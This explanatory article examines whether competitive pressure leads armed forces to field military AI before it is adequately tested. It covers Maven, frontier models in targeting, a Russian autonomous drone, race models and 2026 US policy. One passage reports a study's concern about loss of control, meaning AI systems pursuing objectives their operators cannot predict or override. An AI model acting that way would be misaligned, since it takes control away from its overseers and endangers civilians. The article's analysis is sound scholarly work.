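# Military AI fielded under competitive pressure and the risk of serious errors

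## Where armed forces use AI and why haste is thought dangerous

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that normally takes human intelligence, such as recognizing a vehicle in a photograph, ranking targets or steering a drone. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) counted 378 uses of it as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. These uses include clerical work and helping officers choose bombing targets.

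Armed forces have been quick to field many AI systems, that is, to give them to units for real operations, and the January 2026 US strategy for military AI puts speed first. One reason is competitive pressure, the belief that a rival will gain an advantage if one's own side fields a system later. Critics, including the defense analyst Paul Scharre in a 2021 article, argue that this haste makes serious mistakes more likely. To judge that argument, readers need to know what the systems do, where in an attack they do it, and how armed forces normally find out whether a system works.

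### Four kinds of use

Drones film far more than analysts can watch, and object-recognition software is meant to close that gap. Engineers train a model on pictures that people have labeled. The model then marks a patch of a new image and gives it a label and a score for how well the patch fits that label. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage from the Middle East for possible militant hideouts. Maven now points analysts to unusual activity in near real time, according to GAO. The model's labels are still guesses, and a label that correctly identifies a truck may leave open whose truck it is.

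*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that military AI reduced harm in early experiments in Somalia, despite hopes that better recognition would spare civilians. Civilian harm rose when the software was introduced, although the timing alone cannot show that the software was the cause.

A decision-support system not only sorts information but also recommends actions, such as targets, to the people who decide. Project Maven has grown into one. The Maven Smart System, built by the US company Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into a single picture of the battlefield. It then proposes which unit should strike a target, with what munition and from what direction. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that commanders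 used to consult eight or nine separate systems for this. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September, a period that included the US campaign against Iran. Ukraine has a counterpart in Delta, which volunteers began in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in Donbas. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes how Delta now connects a force that uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month.

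Armed forces use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, for planning and staff work. The Pentagon opened a portal to them, GenAI.mil, in December 2025, first with Google's Gemini and later with ChatGPT and Grok. By the end of August 2026 it had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million, and much of what they did with it was routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). A senior official estimated that about half a million people use it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*), and the Pentagon plans to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks too. One official quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) rejects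 any staff product that has not gone through AI at least once.

The same kind of model is also used much closer to the fighting. In late 2024, Anthropic's model Claude became part of Maven, where commanders could ask for lists of radar stations or missile batteries and have the software rank them by importance. The Pentagon has since replaced Claude there with other companies' models after a dispute over contract terms. A newer tool uses AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, and aims to give commanders new target options "within seconds" (Tucker, 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*).

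An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. On July 6, 2026, Russian drones attacked a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators who examined wreckage from such drones found cameras and a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars, but no antenna through which an operator could have steered them. One computer held images of the terrain, and experts who read the drone's code reported that it showed what kinds of target the drone could recognize. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times, says experts believe an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a gas station, and the drone then picks the exact point to hit, perhaps a propane tank. *Fully autonomous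 Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first people Russia has killed without a human in the loop. The evidence comes from one side of the war, but New York Times reporters photographed the computer module in two similar drones.

With most AI-equipped drones in Ukraine, an operator chooses the target and machine vision locks on for the final approach, so the drone can still hit when jamming cuts the radio link. Such systems typically do not find, select and engage targets by themselves, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. CSIS's own publications disagree about how far Russia has gone beyond that. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, and keeps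 revising it despite civilian casualties. *Defining Autonomy* concludes that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone, though Russia has come closest. The answer depends largely on how much of the search a drone must do alone to count as autonomous.

### The steps of a strike

A strike has roughly six steps: find, identify, check, approve, attack and assess. Suppose a missile launcher is under some trees at the edge of a town. Someone first has to notice it, and a recognition model can help by searching hours of footage and flagging a few seconds. Analysts must then identify what the object is and whose it is. The model gives a label and a score, and a system like Maven shows these alongside radar and communications data from the same spot.

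Officers then compare the target's location with lists of sites they must not hit, estimate how many civilians are nearby and ask lawyers whether the law of war permits the attack. Software influences these checks indirectly when it proposes a munition and a direction of attack, since both affect what else the blast will reach.

A commander gives approval, and Klare notes that officially human officers review every target before a strike order goes out. By then, though, the software has drawn up and ranked the list, which affects what the commander sees and in what order. The commander can go from target to strike package by clicking on one screen. During the attack, AI may guide the weapon over the last stretch. Afterward, analysts assess the damage and decide whether to strike again. A frontier model lets Maven review the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, and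 the six steps begin again.

With an autonomous weapon, human approval comes before the target is identified. If the reconstruction of the Zaporizhzhia strike is right, the operator approved an attack on a place before launch, and the drone identified its target only on arrival. With no radio link, nobody could check what the drone had found. The line between such a weapon and decision support is less clear than it looks, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons defines an autonomous weapon by its ability to select and engage targets without an operator, and does not specify hardware. CSIS argues that targeting software with this ability should therefore count as a weapon system too.

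### How armed forces test a system before fielding it

A new system normally goes through two main stages of testing. In developmental testing, engineers check whether it meets its specifications. They test a recognition model by running it on labeled images that were not in its training data, then counting the objects it missed and its false alarms. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2026) covers this stage for machines that act with little or no operator involvement, and treats testing them as a new kind of problem.

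Operational testing comes next. Ordinary users try the system under realistic conditions, which may include bad weather and someone playing the enemy. These conditions can cover a lot. For cybersecurity alone, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) lists maintainers, help desks, training, tactics and any other system that exchanges data with the one being tested. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office) oversees these trials independently of the people who develop and buy the system. In December 2024 it issued rules specifically for AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). They also cover live-fire testing, in which testers use real munitions to learn how lethal or vulnerable a system is.

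The second stage matters because the technical measures used in the first may not correlate directly with performance in operations, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2025). A model might find 95% of the tanks in a set of test images and still be useless to a crew that gets a false alarm every minute.

Testing also takes time because rare faults take many trials to find. If a fault appears in a share *p* of uses, the chance that *n* independent trials all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want to be 95% sure of seeing the fault at least once must bring that chance down to 5%, which takes about 3/*p* trials. That means roughly 300 trials for a fault in one use out of 100, and about 3,000 for one in 1,000. The United States struck 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its campaign against Iran. A force that used a system once for each of that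 many targets would encounter a one-in-1,000 fault about 13 times.

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the trials resemble the operations and that the system stays the same. Frontier models change often. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, gave this as a reason for using several vendors' models at once, telling reporters in September 2026 that "every month this industry changes — maybe every week", according to Vincent. Using several vendors is sensible purchasing, but when one model replaces another, evidence from trials of the first applies only in part to the second.

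### What counts as a consequential error

A consequential error is a mistake that kills the wrong people, loses forces or widens a conflict. Such errors predate military AI. In September 2016, the year before Project Maven began, a US strike in Somalia killed up to 22 members of friendly forces, according to Shabibi. An error may start in software, outdated data or human judgment, and it is often hard to tell afterward which was the cause.

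An attack can usefully be called an error if the people who ordered it would have called it off had they known the facts. If a crew attacks a wedding convoy because they mistake it for a column of fighters, the deaths are an error. A commander who orders a strike on an arms depot knowing it will kill the family next door has not made an error in this sense, even if a court finds the strike unlawful.

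The Zaporizhzhia strike probably wasn't a consequential error either. If an operator did program the gas station as the target, the drone went where its users sent it. The attack killed three civilians and may well have been a crime, but more testing would not have prevented the deaths. The strike would have been a consequential error if the operator had sent the drone to a military fuel depot and the drone had mistaken the gas station for the depot.

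Misuse means using a working system for a purpose that the law or agreed rules forbid. Part of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about this. Vincent reports that the company wanted contract terms to keep its models out of mass surveillance of US citizens, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes". Surveillance software can work flawlessly and still violate people's rights. Testing can reduce errors but does little against misuse or intended harm, because making a weapon more reliable also makes it more effective for bad purposes.

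### The argument in five premises

The case against haste concerns errors, and it rests on five premises:

1. Rivals press each other to field AI early.
2. Early fielding means less testing.
3. Military tasks expose weaknesses that testing would have found.
4. People do not reliably catch the resulting errors.
5. Some of those errors are grave, or spread.

If all five hold, competitive pressure makes consequential errors more likely. The war in Ukraine is the usual example of the first. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will lead armed forces to remove humans from targeting completely.

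A skeptic can deny any of the five premises. A force might hold back and let its rival make the damaging mistakes. It might field systems early by cutting paperwork rather than testing. Testing might miss the weaknesses anyway, so an extra year of it would help little. Officers might catch most of the bad recommendations, and the errors they missed might be fewer or smaller than those tired analysts make without software. If only the first premise were false, hasty fielding would still be dangerous, but its cause would be something other than rivalry, perhaps a vendor's salesmanship, and a treaty between rivals would do little to prevent it.

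Those who favor speed answer that delay also causes deaths and can lose wars, because soldiers keep doing dangerous work that machines could take over, while an enemy that has fielded its systems learns from every engagement. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture." Graham (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that the Pentagon's top AI officer has dismissed calls for a slowdown in AI development as "unilateral disarmament."

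## When competition leads states to accept more risk

Scharre (2021) argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that competition over military AI is dangerous but is not an arms race, although officials who want to move fast and many of their critics often call it one. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires two or more comparable countries whose military spending grows abnormally fast because each is reacting to the other. Military budgets normally grow by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20 to 25%. US military spending on AI research and development was about $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, or 0.7% of the defense budget, which is far too little to qualify. That figure is now old, but the worry that competition will lead governments to cut testing does not depend on it, because a government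 can skip tests without spending more.

Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma," which the political scientist Robert Jervis used in 1978 to describe how many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. The others respond, and everyone may end up worse off. In World War I, Germany developed chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained much. But a security dilemma can arise without haste, since two countries could test every AI weapon for ten years and still feel threatened by each other's weapons.

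Competitive pressure is a government's belief that fielding a system late would put it at a disadvantage. A government can hold this belief even if its rival is not hurrying and nobody's budget is growing. Scharre worries that this pressure could start a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which each side fields systems before testing them fully because it expects the other to do the same.

Skipping tests has led to deaths before. The developers of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, planned 103 tests of vortex ring state, a condition in which a descending rotor loses lift in its own turbulence. Under schedule pressure, they carried out 33. In April 2000, an Osprey entered that condition and crashed, killing 19 service members. The program manager blamed the pressure on a funding deadline, and it did not come from a foreign rival. The case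 is therefore good evidence that haste is dangerous, but not that competition between states causes it.

Slow procurement does not prevent risky decisions either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from first concept to first operational deployment, yet the Pentagon put it into production before its first test flight.

Much of the argument that rivalry itself leads states to take more risk rests on mathematical models. These models can show when states would have a reason to do so, but they cannot prove that governments behave as assumed.

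### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*; otherwise it works.

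Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and that all choose the same *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/*µ*. It also loses about ε/*n*, which is the extra chance of disaster multiplied by the 1/*n* chance that it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

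*s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams, full enmity and *µ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, it ends in disaster 80% of the time. If two teams have half as much enmity, both choose complete safety. Raising *µ* to 2 has the same effect, because skill then matters more and cutting corners matters less.

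Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that disaster can become more likely when teams know more about capabilities. If two teams are bitter enemies and *µ* = 2, they take no risk when neither knows any team's capability. The chance of disaster is 33% when each knows only its own capability, and 42% when each also knows the other's. A team that knows it is weak will gamble, so the disasters in the 33% case come mostly from races between two weak teams. When capabilities are public, any close race is dangerous, and close races are more common than races between two weak teams. At lower levels of enmity, however, public capabilities can be safer than private ones.

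More competitors usually mean more danger. But extra teams can reduce the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took big risks.

This model suits a race to build one decisive machine. It fits targeting software less well, because the side that comes second still fields its system and can have accidents.

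### When rivalry makes the race more or less dangerous

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, set up a similar race between two states but let luck play a part. A state with score *k*₁ beats one with score *k*₂ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))),

where *m* is the race's decisiveness, or how much a small lead matters. Suppose two states are level and one of them lowers its safety by 0.1. If *m* is 1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 52.5%, which is hardly worth a disaster. If *m* is 20, it rises to 88%. More decisive races are therefore usually more dangerous.

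States can therefore be expected to take more care early on, when nobody knows which approach will work. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this pattern in the history of the atomic bomb. American, German and Soviet physicists at first published important results on nuclear fission in open journals, and secrecy and haste came later, when a bomb looked feasible. In 1945 the United States went ahead with the Trinity test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. By then, however, physicists had done the calculations and found this improbable, so the test is weaker evidence of corner-cutting than it looks.

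Whether openness is dangerous also depends on how decisive a lead is. When a tiny lead settles the race, bitter enemies take more risks if they know each other's capabilities, as in the earlier model. But openness is safer than each state knowing only its own capabilities when luck matters more, because a state that learns it is far behind has little reason to take risks.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens when the loser's system can cause a disaster too, which is closer to the case of two armed forces that both field AI. Each state then controls only part of the overall risk, so it benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer of them. Both states choose half as much safety as they would if only the winner could cause a disaster, provided that enmity is total, neither state knows its own capability, and the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's. If autocracies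 mind disasters less than democracies do, a democracy will choose less safety against an autocratic rival than against another democracy.

In these models each state chooses once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) instead models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period a state can wait or deploy what it has. The most powerful version it can build gives it the best chance of winning but also the highest chance of a disaster. If it waits long enough it will learn to use the technology safely, but its rival may win in the meantime.

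According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the state that is behind does not use a risky technology when enmity is moderate or its own technology is poor. In those conditions, catching up increases the danger because it gives that state something worth deploying. When enmity is high and the laggard's technology is fairly good, the laggard uses it despite the risk, since it has a real chance of winning now and may not have one later. The leader may also take more risk, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In this case, the danger falls if the laggard catches up, because both states can then be more careful.

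Some experimental evidence supports the idea that competitors who fall behind take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed them toward the unsafe option. The participants were not running an army and no lives were at stake, so the result is evidence of how people respond to losing, but it reveals little about how a defense ministry would.

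Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. In one numerical example with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above that level, the laggard may hold back, and above about 20% the leader may as well. Reducing the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. But if the states would deploy their most powerful versions anyway, making those versions safer reduces the chance of a disaster.

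All three models agree about enmity. It may have no effect if the race is already safe, but it never makes the race safer.

### A worked example

In these models a disaster mostly hurts everyone, whereas many military accidents hurt mainly the side that owns the system. Stafford and colleagues point out that aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people during World War II, when the US military moved quickly from biplanes to jets. Their main results also hold when the risk falls mainly on the side that owns the system. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a similar race, in which developers who ignore safety move faster but may lose everything they have gained in a setback.

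A game with invented numbers shows why a state might accept a risk to itself. Two states can each either test a new system or rush it into service untested. The system's military advantage is worth 10. If both states test or both rush, they split the 10 equally. If only one rushes, it gets all 10. A tested system has a 5% chance of an accident, and an untested one has a 20% chance. An accident reduces its owner's payoff by *L*.

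Rushing gains a state 5 whether its rival tests (10 instead of 5) or rushes (5 instead of 0). It also raises the chance of an accident by 15 percentage points, which adds an average loss of 0.15*L*. Both states therefore rush if 0.15*L* is less than 5, which means *L* is below 33.3, and both test if *L* is above that.

If *L* is 30, the average results for one state are:

| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
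|---|---|---|
| **State tests** | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| **State rushes** | 4 | −1 |

Each state does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Both therefore rush and get −1 each, whereas they would each get 3.5 if both tested. They split the prize equally either way, but rushing makes the accident risk four times as high for both. Both would benefit if each could credibly promise to test, which is the basic case for a treaty.

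*L* includes only the owner's losses from an accident, such as dead soldiers or lost aircraft. Suppose each accident also does 100 worth of harm to people in a third country. Two untested systems do 40 worth of harm to these outsiders on average (2 × 0.20 × 100), while two tested ones do 10. The extra 30 is three times the prize, but it doesn't change either state's decision, which still depends only on whether 0.15*L* is less than 5.

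In practice, some of the harm from an error falls on the state that fielded the system. A strike on the wrong ship can start a war, and a government that kills civilians can lose its allies. But if the game is a roughly accurate model, competition will lead states to weaken the tests that protect foreign civilians sooner than those that protect their own pilots.

The outcome depends heavily on how much a state gains by moving first, which is a simpler form of decisiveness. If a state that rushed alone got 6 and the other got 4, a state would gain only 1 by rushing and would do so only if *L* were below 6.7. Two states with *L* = 30 would then test.

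In the game, safer technology can also lead to more accidents. If *L* is 40, both states test, and each has a 5% chance of an accident. Suppose engineers halve the accident rate of untested systems to 10%. Rushing now adds only 2 to a state's average loss (0.05 × 40) and still gains it 5. Both states therefore rush, and the accident rate doubles from 5% to 10%.

### Do armed forces want reliable weapons?

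Soldiers do not want weapons that fail, which is a good reason to think *L* is often high. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) writes that armed forces are often conservative about new capabilities, and that the added risks of AI could make leaders more careful about where they use it. Horowitz is concerned mainly with nuclear weapons. A state that is confident its nuclear forces could survive a first strike and retaliate has little to gain and much to lose from dangerous uses of AI.

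Theory partly supports this. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 study of AI companies, summarizes a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two firms approach a safety threshold and share the risk of a disaster. The firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Similarly, both states in the worked example test once an accident would be harmful enough.

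Experience with older weapons is also somewhat reassuring, because it shows that armed forces can adopt a technology without using it everywhere. Horowitz says in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s. Scharre notes that where combat is too fast for people, militaries have so far used automation for limited tasks, such as defending ships and bases against incoming missiles.

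Militaries tolerate more accidents than most organizations. More than 5,000 US service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, and accidents caused nearly 32% of all deaths in the force. Scharre describes this as business as usual. Commanders have to train people for dangerous work, and they weigh the risk of an accident against the loss of a useful capability.

Officials may also misjudge the risk. Horowitz describes a "hype" period early in a technology's life, when people overestimate how well it works and become less likely to look for errors. Suppose officials believe that an untested system has an 8% chance of an accident when the true figure is 20%. With *L* = 100, they will think that rushing gains them 5 and raises their expected loss by 3, when it actually raises it by 15. Even officials who care a great deal about reliability can therefore rush. Scharre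 adds that pressure inside an organization can distort how people see risks, as some have argued happened before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986.

Even people who judge the risk correctly may be unable to buy a reliable system. *Machine Failing* (2024) examines how flaws in how armed forces acquire and develop software contribute to accidents, and discusses the navigation software on the destroyer USS John S. McCain. The US Navy surely wanted software that let the crew steer the ship safely. Self-interest probably does most to maintain standards when failures are easy to notice and hurt a state's own troops, and less when they are rare or harm people elsewhere.

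### The cost of waiting

The game has so far left out the lives and battles that a force may lose while it waits for tests to finish. *D* stands for this loss from delay.

With *L* = 30, two states that both test now get 3.5 − *D* each, compared with −1 if both rush. If *D* is more than 4.5, both are better off rushing, and competition is not to blame because a state with no rival would rush too. If *D* is 2, a state with no rival would test, so only competition makes it rush. People who warn about the harm from delay are therefore right that rushing is sometimes better, even for a government that cares about safety, but they need to show that *D* is large enough. This is harder when accidents also harm outsiders. If an accident also does 100 worth of harm in a third country, *D* has to be more than 19.5 before rushing is better for everyone taken together.

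*D* is probably largest in wartime, when soldiers die every day, and smallest for a system that a force may not use for years. It is also hard to know in advance, because a recognition model saves lives only if it works under battlefield conditions, and a force has to test it to find out whether it does. A force can also take a course between waiting and rushing, such as using a system for supply runs while still testing whether it can choose targets.

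Those who favor speed can also argue that a military lead prevents wars by deterring attacks. CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), by the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig, accepts that the United States has strong reasons to seek technological superiority, but objects that "deterrence is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents". A more advanced force has more new and complicated systems that can go wrong. Danzig expects the US national security establishment to lose control of what it creates "on a number of occasions and in a number of ways".

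Danzig also argues that other countries almost always copy a new technology soon after it appears, and that they are likely to have lower safety standards and less funding for safety work. If so, a state that rushes gets the full 10 only for a while, and its rivals' copies then add new accident risks for everyone. Danzig says no one can reliably estimate how large these risks are.

### Races that are partly imagined

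A government can feel competitive pressure even when nobody is racing against it. In Foreign Affairs (2019), Scharre argued that countries have more to fear from the perception of a race, which could lead all of them to field unsafe AI, than from falling behind. In the worked example, a state without a rival wins the whole prize of 10 whether or not it tests. With *L* = 30 and no penalty for delay, its payoff is 8.5 if it tests and 4 if it rushes. If it wrongly believes it has a rival, it rushes and ends up 4.5 worse off.

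The United States has raced to build weapons against rivals that turned out to be behind. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Albert Einstein had urged President Roosevelt to act on the atomic bomb, but later wrote that he would have done nothing for it if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

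Bad information is only part of the cause. Once a program has money and staff, it may not slow down even when the rival turns out to be less of a threat. The United States kept building missiles after 1961 and had more than 1,000 by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the former Pentagon analyst Daniel Ellsberg, who wrote that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

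Governments also make the opposite mistake of underestimating a rival, so one that assumed every race was imaginary would sometimes be caught unprepared. Before the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, the United States had underestimated Soviet progress and given its own satellite program a low priority.

A false belief in a race can lead to the same shortcuts as a true one, so untested weapons are no less worrying if the race is imagined. The remedy may differ, however, because better intelligence might be enough to address an imagined race, while a state that slows down alone in a real one may be worse off. Scharre advises officials to stop talking about an "AI arms race" because such talk could encourage other countries to hurry.

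### Smaller wars

Most research on AI and the risk of war is about great powers such as the United States and China. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, August 2026) covers other conflicts, including civil wars, proxy wars and wars between a great power and a smaller state. There were 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since records began in 1946.

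Kempkey and colleagues suggest that such wars could pressure armed groups and governments to deploy AI hastily. The wars are often long, and every month of delay is a disadvantage. There may also be less international oversight. If making an AI system safer also makes it slower or less capable, people who are afraid of losing may accept less safety. Kempkey and colleagues worry about ordinary errors, but their main concern is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues objectives that its operators cannot reliably predict or override.

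Kempkey and colleagues also give reasons to doubt their own argument. War could make commanders more cautious about unpredictable systems, because a failure in battle can be disastrous. Safer systems might perform almost as well, leaving no reason to give up safety. They are also not sure that small wars add much to the pressure that competition over AI already creates. They call this route to disaster "plausible but highly conditional" and do not estimate its probability, although they do for some other risks in their study.

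In terms of the worked example, a war raises both the value of fielding a system first and the damage from an accident, and it is unclear which rises more. The war in Ukraine shows signs of both effects. Civilian casualties have not stopped Russia's work on the V2U, but operators still choose the targets of most AI-equipped drones. That may be due to the limits of the technology as much as to caution.

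## What armed forces have done to field AI faster

A government can field AI sooner by cutting paperwork or testing, but cutting testing lets more faults reach the battlefield. The clearest evidence of what governments have done comes from the United States, which has published its military AI strategy. Congress's auditors have also examined two of the offices that are supposed to check new systems. Evidence about Ukraine, Russia, Israel and China is thinner and comes mostly from journalists, think tanks and a few officers.

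### The January 2026 US strategy

Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, signed the strategy on January 9, 2026. He used the word "race" five times in the six-page memo (Department of War, 2026) but named no rival country, though a classified annex may be more specific. He wrote that the United States already leads and that the pace of American AI companies is fueling the race.

Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to report every month on how quickly seven flagship projects deploy their systems. The office must also rank a longer list of AI projects by speed and impact. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps the mission. Hegseth did not ask for any measure of how often a system is wrong. The closest measure is a benchmark for "model objectivity", whose main purpose is to keep out models with ideological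 "tuning".

Hegseth also wants the latest frontier models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. Whether that leaves enough time for testing depends on how rare a fault testers need to find and how long each trial takes. They need about 3,000 trials to find a fault that occurs once in 1,000 uses, which takes a month if a computer can run and score 100 trials a day. But if each trial is an exercise in which officers plan a strike with the model, a team might manage only ten a day. A month would then yield 300 trials, only enough to find a fault that occurs about once in 100 uses. The 30 days must also cover contracts and security approvals, although a company could give testers access before the public release.

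A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, alongside contracting, hiring and data sharing. The board cannot waive tests that Congress has written into law, including operational and live-fire tests for major weapon programs. The operational test office's 2024 rules for AI and the directive on autonomous weapons are only department policy, so the board could presumably waive parts of either, but that does not mean it has done so. Many of the barriers that the Pentagon has removed probably had little to do with safety, and *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) calls their removal long overdue even though it criticizes the strategy.

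Hegseth justified these orders by saying that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" for how well a system's behavior matches what its designers or users want, but Hegseth did not define the word and may have meant something looser, such as agreement among Pentagon offices. He gave no evidence for the claim, though it is probably true of some uses. A clerk can correct a model's bad draft, and waiting a year for a better model would waste a lot of clerks' time. But the seven projects range from office software to Agent Network, which is developing AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", meaning carrying out the steps that lead to an attack. The claim may not hold for Agent Network, where an error can do far more harm.

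In November 2025, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," Military Times reports. Acquisition risk is roughly the chance that a program buys something that doesn't work, and operational risk is the danger to forces in the field. Accepting that trade makes sense if soldiers' current equipment is worse than a new system with undiscovered faults, but it fails if the faults turn up in combat, where they add to operational risk. By January, Hegseth was calling obstacles in test and evaluation "operational risks," according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

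The Pentagon has had trouble moving as fast as Hegseth ordered. He gave the seven projects six months, until July 9, 2026, to have intended users demonstrate their systems. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon missed the deadline and has said nothing about the projects' progress. Work did continue on Swarm Forge, which pairs combat units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting. In June the AI office chose 25 companies for a Swarm Forge event, according to Jamison (2026), in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*. But the Pentagon launched Agent Network only in late June, according to Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*. That left users about two weeks to prepare a demonstration. The GenAI.mil portal, also one of the seven, was already in wide use, so the Pentagon cannot have been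 late with all of them.

A missed deadline could mean that testers insisted on testing properly, that the technology didn't work yet, or that the projects were short of staff. Missed deadlines have not made the Pentagon more patient. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth proposed the command at the end of September 2026, and that exactly two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for firming up the plan.

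### The June 2026 presidential memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gives similar orders to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other security agencies. The agencies must make the most advanced frontier models widely available "without delay" and remove unnecessary barriers to deployment. But the memorandum also requires assurance, meaning evidence and procedures that justify confidence in a system. AI has to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and agencies have to test it rigorously. Under the memorandum's demanding definitions, a robust system, for example, maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including some outside its intended operating conditions.

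Commentators have paid more attention to the order to speed up. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift toward putting adoption first. Kane and Chaudhry write that NSPM-11 requires agencies to deploy new models within a month, but that rule comes from Hegseth's January strategy. The only 30-day limit in NSPM-11 concerns contracts. An agency that makes an exception to keep working with a company that has repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies must report the exception to the White House within 30 days.

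NSPM-11 gave agencies 120 days, until October 3, to change their purchasing so that they could take on new models quickly. The defense secretary and the director of national intelligence had the same 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. But the order to adopt models without delay applied from the first day, so agencies were supposed to move quickly without the standard methods for at least about four months.

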